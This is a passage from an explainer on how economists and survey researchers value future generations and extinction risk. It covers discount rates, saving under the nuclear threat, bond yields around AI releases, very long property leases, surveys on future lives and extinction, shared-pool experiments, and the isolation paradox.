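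The dynasty in this example has an altruism parameter of 1. Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a gene, where each birth counts for slightly less than half because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Births then only partly make up for deaths, so some of m stays in the discount rate. An altruism parameter below 1 would have a similar effect. All of M stays in the discount rate in every version.

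Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to accept a higher extinction risk will become more impatient. The two argue that long-term investments then look less attractive, including those that would prevent extinction. Less prevention raises the risk, which makes people more impatient still. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one reason why governments spend too little on protection against pandemics, climate change and advanced AI.

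The calculation uses the risk people believe in. Growiec and Prettner think most political decisions assume that M is close to zero because extinction has never happened. Even a belief in a 1% yearly risk would be hard to detect in people's behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and note that economists typically use about 5% in macroeconomic models.

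### Whether higher risk weakens the case for prevention

The argument works for spending that doesn't change M but whose payoff depends on it. A sea wall that would protect a town in 2080 is worth less if there may be no town by then. Spending on AI safety is different because it is meant to lower M. Growiec and Prettner accept that people could approve an intervention they believed would reduce the risk, and would then become more patient again. They call this the "only exception" to their argument, but it is a large one because it covers every serious attempt to prevent extinction.

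Their own model can be used to work out what prevention is worth. Suppose every year brings the dynasty the same amount of wellbeing. With a constant extinction risk, the expected number of years is 1/M, which is 1,000 years if M is 0.1% and 100 years if M is 1%. The gains from four interventions, measured in years of the dynasty's wellbeing, are:

| Intervention | This year's risk is 0.1% | This year's risk is 1% |
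|---|---|---|
| Remove this year's risk, with the same risk returning every later year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Remove this year's risk, with a risk of 0.1% in every later year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Cut this year's risk by 0.05 percentage points, with the original risk returning every later year | 0.5 years | 0.05 years |
| Halve the risk in every year | 1,000 years | 100 years |

In the first row, removing a 1% risk prevents ten times as much danger as removing a 0.1% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. The two effects cancel, so a tenfold rise in the discount rate leaves the value of prevention unchanged. In the second row, the danger is temporary, as it might be if AI were riskiest while developers were still learning to control it. A higher risk then makes prevention worth more.

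The last two rows support Growiec and Prettner. If the danger is permanent and an intervention either removes a small, fixed amount of it or halves it, a higher risk makes the intervention less valuable, because humanity probably won't last long anyway. Whether acknowledging the risk weakens the case for prevention therefore depends on how long the danger lasts and how much of it the intervention removes.

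Even selfish people would pay something to avoid extinction. With m at 2%, removing a lasting 0.1% extinction risk for one year is worth about 17 days of wellbeing to a selfish person, and removing a lasting 1% risk for one year is worth about four months. The dynasty gains a full year in both cases, so it values prevention 21 times as much as the selfish person at 0.1% risk but only three times as much at 1%. Getting the altruism parameter right therefore matters less when extinction risk is high and permanent than when it is low.

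### Saving under the nuclear threat

Economists used the Cold War to test whether people save less when they fear a catastrophe. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared American saving with measures of the perceived threat, including the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Every test showed a large effect on private saving, though Slemrod did not consider them conclusive. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, attributed the pattern to people's shorter horizons, which make them less willing to put off consumption.

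Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, found a similar pattern across 19 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That difference is suspiciously large, given that Americans' net private saving was only about 7.5% of national output in 1981–86. With 19 countries, it is also hard to rule out other national differences that affect both fear and saving.

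Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided that problem by comparing individual Americans surveyed by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and the link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is the most direct evidence of the three, although people with little saved may also be more pessimistic about the future for reasons the survey didn't measure.

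Even if fear of nuclear war did reduce saving, that wouldn't show that people had been saving for their heirs. A nuclear war could kill the savers themselves, and in Growiec and Prettner's model such a risk raises a selfish person's discount rate by as much as a devoted parent's. To isolate concern for descendants, researchers would need to study people who expect to live out their own lives but doubt that anyone will come after them, as in Scheffler's infertility scenario. The same problem would arise if a survey showed people saving less because of AI, since most AI catastrophe scenarios also threaten the respondents.

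### Interest rates and expectations about AI

If enough people saved less because they expected AI to cause extinction, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, since they would have less need to save. They use the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, this time to predict the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% would give 31%. Extinction risk adds to δ, so a perceived risk of 5% a year would raise the rate by about 5 percentage points.

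In an earlier version of their paper, posted in January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They inferred that either powerful AI was still decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

The prediction about growth has several exceptions. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could keep extra money valuable even to rich people. And if people expect growth but are very unsure about it, they may save more as a precaution. The prediction about extinction is more robust, because in all of these cases people can't use their savings after they die. But rates would not move if neither households nor investors foresaw the danger.

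Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return investors get by buying it at its current price. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from four companies, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, some by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

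Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and changed little around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi tested the result against thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates and the dates of events such as central bank meetings and big technology conferences. Many of the falls were larger than chance would easily explain.

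Taken at face value, falling yields mean that good news about AI progress made investors less worried about extinction, less hopeful about growth, or both. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that a typical release would have to reduce the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, where an extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases the reductions add up to 2.9 points, so if this were the whole explanation, investors would have had to put the yearly probability at 2.9% or more in November 2022. That seems very high for a time when few investors were thinking about AI.

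Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that extinction risk is not the sole explanation. If an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one mature on the same day, extinction before then would make both worthless. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore move their prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, however, ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones.

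Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors do expect AI to speed up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches households that already save a large share of their wealth. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would make government debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default.

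The response of yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This difference is hard to explain if all AI progress is treated alike.

A shorter window gives a much smaller effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, and many economists attribute this partly to AI. When Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI releases, their four estimates of the natural rate had fallen by 0.23 to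 0.35 percentage points.

That is only about 0.01 points per release. The two studies measure different rates, but most of the movement Andrews and Farboodi found evidently happened outside those three days, much of it before the release. News may have leaked, since outside experts sometimes get early access, but a longer window also gives unrelated events more time to affect bonds. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that AI news has pushed interest rates up.

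Even a clear rise in interest rates would be weak evidence of how much people care about their descendants. In a dynastic model, the δ in the Ramsey formula combines limited altruism, pure time preference and the perceived risk of extinction, and the market rate also includes expected growth. A selfish investor who feared extinction and a devoted parent who expected an economic boom could demand the same higher return.

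### Property leases that last for centuries

Most government bonds mature within 30 years, but some property contracts run for centuries. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home as a freehold, which lasts forever, or as a leasehold, which lasts for a fixed term. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of freeholds with those of leases that run for 99 to 999 years. The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical home shows what buyers will pay today to own the home after the first century.

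If rents never changed and buyers discounted them at 5% a year, rents more than 100 years away would make up less than 1% of a freehold's value. At 2% they would make up about 14%. Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases, which exclude those later rents, sold for at least 10% less than freeholds, and calculated that buyers discounted rents a century away at less than 2.6% a year. *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, by Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, found that the discount rate for property falls steeply as the horizon lengthens.

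*The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) found a similar decline in discount rates using older sales records, which contain more short leases because leaseholders had no right to extend them before 1993. Net of rent growth, the rate was about 3% at 100 years.

A recent replication, *Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026), raises doubts about the British evidence. It used public records for the same places and years as the original study and again found that shorter leases sold for less. But the link disappeared when Silva and Szumilo compared homes in the same building, or accounted for each lease's original length. The original price gap may therefore partly reflect differences between buildings. If lease length makes no difference to prices within a building, buyers may place little value on the distant years, and the true discount rate could be much higher than 2.6%.

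Even if the low rate is right, it doesn't show that buyers care about people a century from now. A childless 70-year-old who plans to sell in ten years still has reason to pay more for a freehold. By then a 100-year lease will have only 90 years left, while the freehold will still last forever, and the next buyer will pay more for it because they can resell it too. Each buyer can be entirely selfish and look only ten years ahead. A dynasty also links the present to the distant future one generation at a time, but those links depend on each parent caring about the next generation.

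The chain depends on people believing there will be someone to sell to. If buyers had thought humanity faced a 5% risk of extinction every year, they would have put its chance of lasting a century at about 0.6% and paid almost nothing extra for a freehold. A large price gap would therefore be some evidence that buyers expected humanity to survive, but a buyer can expect that without wanting to pay anything to make survival more likely.

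## What people say about future generations and extinction

Researchers can ask people directly what they would pay to make humanity's survival more likely. They can also ask about people whom respondents would usually leave out of their wills, such as strangers' great-grandchildren. But respondents rarely have to pay what they say they would.

### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked more than 3,000 Americans to choose between government programmes. In one version, both programmes reduced pollution and cost the same, and there was money for only one. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and programme B would save 200 lives 25 years from now. By varying the numbers and dates, the researchers found that the median respondent treated one life today as equal to 2.3 lives in five years, 6 lives in 25 years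 and 45 lives in a hundred years.

If a generation lasts 25 years, treating six lives one generation from now as equal to one life today implies a generational weight of 1/6, or about 0.17. This is within the range of 0.07 to 0.31 that economists got from models of saving and fertility. But the dynastic utility function applies the weight once per generation, so one life today should equal 6⁴, or 1,296, lives a century from now. The median respondent equated one life today with only 45, valuing those future lives almost thirty times as much as the formula implies.

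Some people seemed to ignore how many lives each option would save. Almost half preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 in a hundred years, and about 10% preferred saving fewer lives later to saving more now.

Respondents' reasons suggest that they cared more about future lives than these figures imply. In the Washington area, Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose the present why. About 31% said that technological progress would provide the means to save future people, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Someone who gives either reason may value future lives as highly as present ones but doubt that programme B is needed or will work. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to indifference.

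Different wording can reverse the result. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, describe a 2003 study in which Shane Frederick offered American voters and students a choice between two programmes. One would save 300 lives in their own generation, and the other would save 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Anyone who gave later lives even slightly less weight should have chosen the first programme, but 80% chose the second. Frederick put several kinds of question to 401 people, and the answers to many of these questions showed no preference for the present generation.

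An even split also appeals to people who like equal shares and haven't thought much about the future. Graham and colleagues had the same worry about their own survey, in which interviewers questioned nearly 10,000 British adults face to face between 2013 and 2015. They first offered three health policies, one of which divided the benefits equally. They then replaced that policy with one that favoured later generations:

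| Policy | Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generations (millions) | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A, first version | 3, 2, 1 | 13% |
| B, first version | 0, 3, 3 | 26% |
| C, first version | 2, 2, 2 | 54% |
| A, second version | 3, 2, 1 | 23% |
| B, second version | 0, 3, 3 | 22% |
| C, second version | 1, 2, 3 | 51% |

The remaining respondents had no preference. When Graham and colleagues changed the question from saving lives to preventing disastrous floods, support for policy A rose to about 30%.

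Every health policy saves six million lives, so policy A is best for anyone who gives later lives less weight, and policy B is best for anyone who gives them more. No fixed generational weight makes policy C the single best choice, but about half of respondents chose it. That share barely changed when C went from an equal split to one that gave grandchildren three times as much as the respondent's own generation. Many people may have picked C as a compromise between A and B. The survey is good evidence that most British adults don't put their own generation first when they don't have to sacrifice anything, but it doesn't give us a value for an altruism parameter.

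### Paying for people outside the family

In November 2020, Steinke and Trautmann (2021, *Preferences for the Far Future*) asked 1,201 people recruited online what share of their after-tax income they would give up to keep the environment stable. Some participants read that it would stay stable for a few decades, within their own lifetime, while others read that it would stay stable for a few centuries and that many of the benefits would come after their death.

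When participants could assume that everyone else would pay the same share, they offered 10.0% of their income for the decades and 9.9% for the centuries. When they didn't know what others would pay, they offered 8.2% and 8.4%.

Taken at face value, the answers suggest that participants cared as much about a future they would never see as about their own. But each participant saw only one time horizon, and centuries of stability are worth far more than decades of it. If people would pay the same amount for either, they may not be responding to the size of the benefit at all. Survey researchers call this insensitivity to scope, and it is common when people value things they never buy. The starting question may also have influenced the answers, because everyone first had to say whether they would give up 10%.

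Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, asked whether people oppose long-term policies because they don't care about future generations or because they don't trust the government to deliver. In 2019 they surveyed between 1,084 and 1,298 people in each of Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to live less well if that would improve life for later generations. Most people in every country answered 5 or higher, though 5 is only the midpoint.

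Support for specific policies was more moderate, and it fell when the question mentioned higher taxes. To compare the two explanations, Fairbrother and colleagues measured how much support rose with concern for future generations and with trust in institutions such as parliament and the news media. In Sweden, a one standard deviation increase in either concern or trust was associated with about one point more support out of ten. Concern mattered more in Spain, and trust mattered more in China.

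Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that distrust may be the more important reason for weak support, but their numbers better support the claim that the two reasons matter about equally. Some of the distrust may also come from disliking the policy, because people who had just been asked about taxes became less confident in government action generally. Even so, the study shows why opposition to a costly long-term policy is poor evidence that people don't care about the future.

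People who expected future generations to be richer were more willing to make sacrifices for them. This is the opposite of what the wealth effect implies, since it gives less weight to benefits for richer people. They also trusted institutions more, so they may have been more confident that their sacrifices would do some good.

### Whether parents care more

If concern for future generations came mainly from love of one's own children, parents should stand out in these surveys. They don't do so consistently:

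| Study | How parents compared with other people |
|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | People with children under 18 favoured saving lives now more strongly, at horizons of 25 years or longer |
| Graham and colleagues | Parents were less likely to put their own generation first when saving lives, but not when preventing floods |
| Fairbrother and colleagues | People with a child at home expressed more concern in all four countries |
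| Steinke and Trautmann | Parents offered about 1.8 percentage points less of their income |

Steinke and Trautmann had expected parents to offer more. They suggest that parents may prefer to keep the money for their own children, because the benefits of a stable environment go to everyone. If so, the same preference could explain both a parent's large bequest and their small contribution to humanity's future. Cropper and colleagues similarly explain their result by saying that parents want to protect their children while they are still children.

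Age has a more consistent effect. In all four studies, older people gave the future less weight or offered less money for it. Economists infer bequest motives mostly from the savings of older people, who express the least concern for later generations in general. Older people may give less weight to distant benefits because they expect fewer years to enjoy them, but that can't explain why they offered less for benefits that come after everyone now alive has died.

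### How bad people think extinction would be

Fairbrother and colleagues also asked whether people wanted more future people to exist, which can't be inferred from bequests. Most respondents were lukewarm about increasing the world's population. Adding a reminder that more people would "get the chance to live" raised support by about 0.7 points out of ten in Sweden and about 0.4 in Spain and China, but had no clear effect in South Korea. Many respondents apparently hadn't considered the value of those lives until reminded.

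Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found something similar for extinction. In their first survey, 78% of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. To find out why, Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

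Someone who cares mainly about the people who die should choose the first difference, since it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad". They gave different groups different versions of the question, and the share who found extinction uniquely bad varied a great deal:

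| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

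The British survey had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855. In a smaller study of Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% in the version with the very good future.

A simple calculation connects these answers to the altruism parameter. Let the deaths of everyone alive count as a loss of 1, and let F be the value of all future generations on the same scale. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people is a loss of 0.8. Killing the remaining 20% adds a loss of 0.2, plus F if the survivors would have recovered fully. The second loss is greater than the first only if F is above 0.6. In models of saving and fertility where economists used their own estimates of time preference, all of a person's descendants together count for between 7% and 44% as much as the person's own wellbeing. A planner who used those figures for F would agree with the large majority who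 did not find extinction uniquely bad.

Answers to the other versions of the question show that this agreement is fragile. Describing a better future gives people a new reason to value it, so it should change their answers. But the reminder about long-term consequences added only that humanity could have a long future if it survived, which respondents could have worked out for themselves. It still roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Either many people don't think about future generations unless prompted, or respondents guessed from the reminder which answer the researcher wanted.

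The infertility version resembles the scenario in which Scheffler expects people to despair. Yet most respondents in both countries thought the larger loss came when the first 80% of people became infertile. They may have been thinking about the grief of people who wanted children. If so, their concern for the living again outweighed their concern for humanity's future.

### Where people rank preventing it

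People give reducing extinction risk a very high priority when they consider it on its own, but a lower one when they rank it against other issues. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans surveyed in July 2022 agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues. It came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

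The same problem affects answers about money. In the 2022 sample, the median estimate of how much the world spends on reducing extinction risk was about 2% of its income, and the median answer for how much it should spend was 11%. If each of the five issues ranked above extinction deserved at least 11%, the six together would take at least 66% of world income. The question also didn't specify how much the spending would reduce the risk, so we can't use the 11% to calculate what people would pay for a given reduction.

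People rank extinction low even though they don't think it is very unlikely. The median American estimate was a 5% chance this century, and the median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%.

In a further study of 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold. Half the participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This made the larger scale of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But participants' priorities hardly changed when they then chose between preventing extinction and issues such as health care and education. In another study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability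 of a disaster by the harm it would do didn't change people's priorities either.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but comparing the two studies makes this less certain. Both measured priorities on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. Americans who had received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first study and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The surrounding questions or the mix of participants may therefore have affected the answers more than either intervention did.

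In all of these questions about priorities, AI was just one example in a list that also included nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. People answered them between July 2022 and March 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so answers might be different now. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* discusses a poll that compared AI with other extinction threats. Such a poll can show how worried people are, but very worried people may still be unwilling to pay much, especially if they doubt the money would help.

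### Experiments with real money

Experiments can make people pay for their generosity, although the "future generations" are usually just later participants. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

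About 68% of people took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full, and none was full by the fourth. When each group voted and everyone received the median amount proposed, all 20 pools in that treatment survived for as long as the game continued.

Voting would have helped even if it had changed nobody's attitude. Suppose generous people always take 10 units, selfish people always take 20, and 68% of people are generous. If the five members of a group decide alone, the pool survives only if all of them are generous, and the probability of that is about 15%. With a vote, three generous members are enough, and the probability rises to about 81%. In the experiment, voting also made people more generous. The share who proposed a fair amount rose to 88%, probably because people no longer had to worry that someone else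 would waste their sacrifice.

The vote worked only when it bound all five members, because if only three had to follow it, the other two could still exhaust the pool. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 84% of pools survived for 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three members.

In the original game, participants knew exactly how much they could safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some of their 415 participants only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units. Voting still preserved the pool far more often than individual choice did. They note that other democratic arrangements, such as electing representatives who decide for the group, can make cooperation worse.

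These results show that a resource can collapse even when most people want to leave something for the next group. Someone who saw only the empty pools would badly underestimate how much the participants cared, and low private spending on humanity's future could mislead us in the same way. The results don't show how much people care about real descendants. Participants in the later study could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and the people they helped were strangers who were already alive.

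Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues (2022), in *Forward-Looking Belief Elicitation Enhances Intergenerational Beneficence*, tested whether drawing attention to the future makes people more generous. In their experiment, 1,378 participants decided in turn whether to contribute to the next person. About 46% contributed without being asked to forecast what later generations would do, compared with more than 60% of those who were asked first. The forecast helped most among people whose own predecessor had left them nothing, who might otherwise have passed the bad treatment on. The question changed how people acted with real money, even though an altruism parameter is supposed to describe a stable feature of a person. Choices in experiments, like survey answers, can therefore depend on what people happen to be thinking about.

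### Weaker empathy for future suffering

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people feel less empathy for someone who suffers in the future. In the first, 399 Americans read about Mary, a jogger who breaks her ankle. Half read that this happens today, and half that it happens 25 years from now. The group that read about the future injury felt slightly less distressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although both groups expected Mary to be in about the same amount of pain.

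A later experiment let each of 2,448 people split $20 between themselves and a charity that reduces air pollution. Those who read that it would help people today gave $10.50 on average, while those who read that it would help people 200 years from now gave $9.89, only 6% less. But the researchers carried out the decisions of just five randomly chosen participants. Each person's decision had about a 1-in-500 chance of being carried out, so the average donation had an expected cost of about two cents.

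Another of the experiments suggests much steeper discounting. Coleman and DeSteno asked 672 people whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years, and on average they leaned towards treating the three. This preference was weaker among people who had just read about someone suffering in the future, even though they felt less distress than people who had read about someone suffering today. Imagining the future seems to make people take it more seriously, even though distant suffering affects them less emotionally. In the last experiment, participants spent 30 seconds imagining the face and sounds of Mary, who would be suffering 200 years from now. This raised their empathy to about the level that others felt for someone suffering today.

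### Comparing the answers with family behaviour

The most obvious objection to surveys is that people can say they are generous without giving anything up. Steinke and Trautmann cite an experiment by Johannes Diederich and Timo Goeschl in which people could pay to cancel one ton of carbon emissions through the European trading system. The median person would pay only €0.30. This seems hard to reconcile with giving up 10% of one's income, though some people may have doubted that the certificates reduced emissions. In another experiment with real money, two thirds of participants spent their entire €69 on planting trees near a city, but the trees would also have given local people somewhere pleasant to walk.

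People may also give answers that make them look good. In Steinke and Trautmann's survey, participants who didn't know what others would pay offered 8.3% of their income on average but expected other people to offer only 4.7%. Either they exaggerated their own generosity or they underestimated other people's, and we can't tell which from the survey. People may be more tempted to look generous in face-to-face interviews, like those in the British survey.

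Insensitivity to scope is a bigger problem than overstatement for valuing extinction. If people overstate every value by half, their answers still help show whether they value one thing ten times as much as another, which isn't true if they offer 10% of their income for any good cause. The value of preventing extinction depends largely on how many generations would follow, and surveys seem least reliable at measuring how much that number matters to people.

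Unlike survey answers, bequests involve real money, and parents have good reason to think about how much they leave. But bequests mostly benefit the giver's own family, and no one can ensure humanity's survival by leaving money in a will. Governments already rely partly on stated preferences to value reductions in people's own risk of death. The case for using surveys is at least as strong when the benefit goes to everyone and no individual can secure it alone.

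Survey answers and families' behavior agree better about the next generation than about distant ones. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent gave people 25 years away about 1/6 the weight of people today, which is close to what families' saving and fertility imply. But the weight fell only to 1/45 at 100 years, a drop of about half per 25-year generation instead of five sixths. If that slower decline continued, all later generations together would count for about 34% as much as the present one, compared with 20% if the weight fell by five sixths every generation. The difference is much larger for any single distant generation. The tenth would get about 24,000 times as much weight under the slower decline as under the faster one.

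People in these surveys seem to care about strangers in the distant future directly, not just through a chain of parents and children. If so, a weight measured within families may not describe their concern for humanity. But their concern may also decline slowly over time because they think of both a hundred and two hundred years from now as simply "the future". A better survey would ask the same people how much they would pay, through a tax everyone had to share, to reduce the risk of extinction by different amounts. It would test whether they offered more for a larger reduction, and more still if humanity's future would be longer.

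## From family preferences to a collective valuation

Even if economists knew exactly how much each person cared about the future, they would still have to combine those preferences into a value for a whole society. What families do for their own children is an unreliable guide to that value, because people may be willing to act as a group when none of them would act alone.

### Saving alone and saving together

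Imagine a country of 1,000 people, each with one child. Each person can spend a pound or save it, and a saved pound becomes £2 for that person's child. People value a pound for their own child at 40p and a pound for anyone else's child at 0.1p. The table shows how much better or worse off a person feels, compared with nobody saving:

| | Everyone else spends | Everyone else saves |
|---|---|---|
| This person spends | £0 | +£2.00 |
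| This person saves | −£0.20 | +£1.80 |

Suppose 1,000 people each have one child, and saving costs each person £1 and gives their child £2. Each person values their own child's gain at 80p, so saving leaves them feeling 20p worse off whatever the others do, and nobody saves. But each person also values the gains to the other 999 children at £2 in total, so if everyone saved, they would each feel £1.80 better off. All 1,000 would vote for a law that made them save. An economist who looked only at their savings would wrongly conclude that they didn't think the next generation was worth the sacrifice.

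Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin developed this argument in the 1960s, and Sen named it the isolation paradox. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) distinguished it from the assurance problem, in which people would save if they were sure everyone else would. Trust can solve the assurance problem, but the isolation paradox needs a binding rule such as a tax. The experiments with shared pools, where voting worked only if it bound everyone, look more like the isolation paradox.

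The paradox arises only for some kinds of concern. Suppose people in the example also value a pound for another adult at 0.25p. If everyone saves, 999 other adults each give up a pound, which a person counts as a loss of about £2.50. Everyone would then feel about 70p worse off under the law and would vote against it. These people value a pound for a child at 40% of a pound for the parent, both in their own family and in others, so they don't meet Sen's condition for the paradox, which is that people favour the next generation more strongly in other families than in their own.

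Someone who cares equally about all strangers, young and old, meets this condition if they put their own consumption ahead of their child's. The condition may not hold for a person who cares about a neighbour's overall wellbeing, including her love for her own child. The neighbour has already decided how much to save, so a person who wants her life to go well by her own standards has no reason to want her to save more.

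Marglin and the economist Otto Eckstein concluded that people want a lower discount rate for public projects than for their private decisions. According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990), they therefore wanted governments to set the rate using both market prices and political decisions. Warr and Wright (1981) disagreed in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In their three-period model, the market rate is correct whether or not the isolation paradox exists.

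Even if people save too little, a government shouldn't necessarily accept projects with low returns. If private investments earn 5% and a public project earns 3%, putting the same money into private investments would do more for the next generation. Parents might also respond to public saving by leaving their children less, as they do under Ricardian equivalence.

Both points matter less for preventing extinction, because a larger inheritance can't benefit descendants who never exist. Preventing extinction also raises a collective problem, even among people who care only about their own descendants. If 100 million families would each pay $100 for the same small reduction in extinction risk to protect their own descendants, that reduction is worth $10 billion to them in total, but no family could buy it alone. Concern for other families' descendants would add to that sum.

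### Caring about other people's children

*Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje 2022) shows how much of this wider concern can be missing from estimates based on saving. In its simplest example, people in two families care about the next generation in both. Suppose each person puts a weight of 0.4 on their own child's total wellbeing (dynastic altruism) and 0.1 on that of the other family's child (cross-dynastic altruism).

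Concern for grandchildren now travels along several routes. A person cares about their own child, who cares about the grandchild, and this contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The person also cares a little about the other family's child, who in turn cares a little about this grandchild, and this adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Continuing in the same way gives these weights:

| Generation | Own family | Other family | Total |
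|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Grandchildren | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.125 |

Total concern halves with each generation, so the generational weight β is 0.5. But in the model each family can leave money only to its own child. This also benefits the other family, who care about that child, but the family leaving the money has no reason to take that benefit into account. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 1, Nesje's formula implies that each family saves about 42% of its wealth, although both would prefer an agreement to save 50%. An economist who inferred β from their saving would get about 0.42.

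As the number of families grows, each one puts less weight on any particular other family, and the saving rate falls towards 40%. In that limit, we cannot infer anything about cross-dynastic altruism from saving. Yet concern for other families is the kind that matters most for the distant future. If there were millions of families, and each person still put a weight of 0.4 on their own family and 0.1 on all the others combined, only about 11% of their concern for the tenth generation would be for their own line.

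Nesje also calculates how a modest amount of hidden concern would change a discount rate that economists use in practice. William Nordhaus, known for his models of climate policy, inferred a pure time preference of 1.5% a year from market returns. Over a 30-year generation, that gives a β of about 0.64. Nesje then adds cross-dynastic altruism worth 10% or 20% of this weight:

| Added cross-dynastic altruism | β | Yearly utility discount rate | Weight on wellbeing in 100 years | Weight on all later generations together |
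|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 1.5% | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.2% | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.9% | 0.41 | 3.2 |

The weight on wellbeing in 100 years rises by 34% in one case and 81% in the other. Concern for any one stranger can be tiny: if the 10% is spread over a billion other families, each family gets one ten-billionth of the weight a person puts on their own child.

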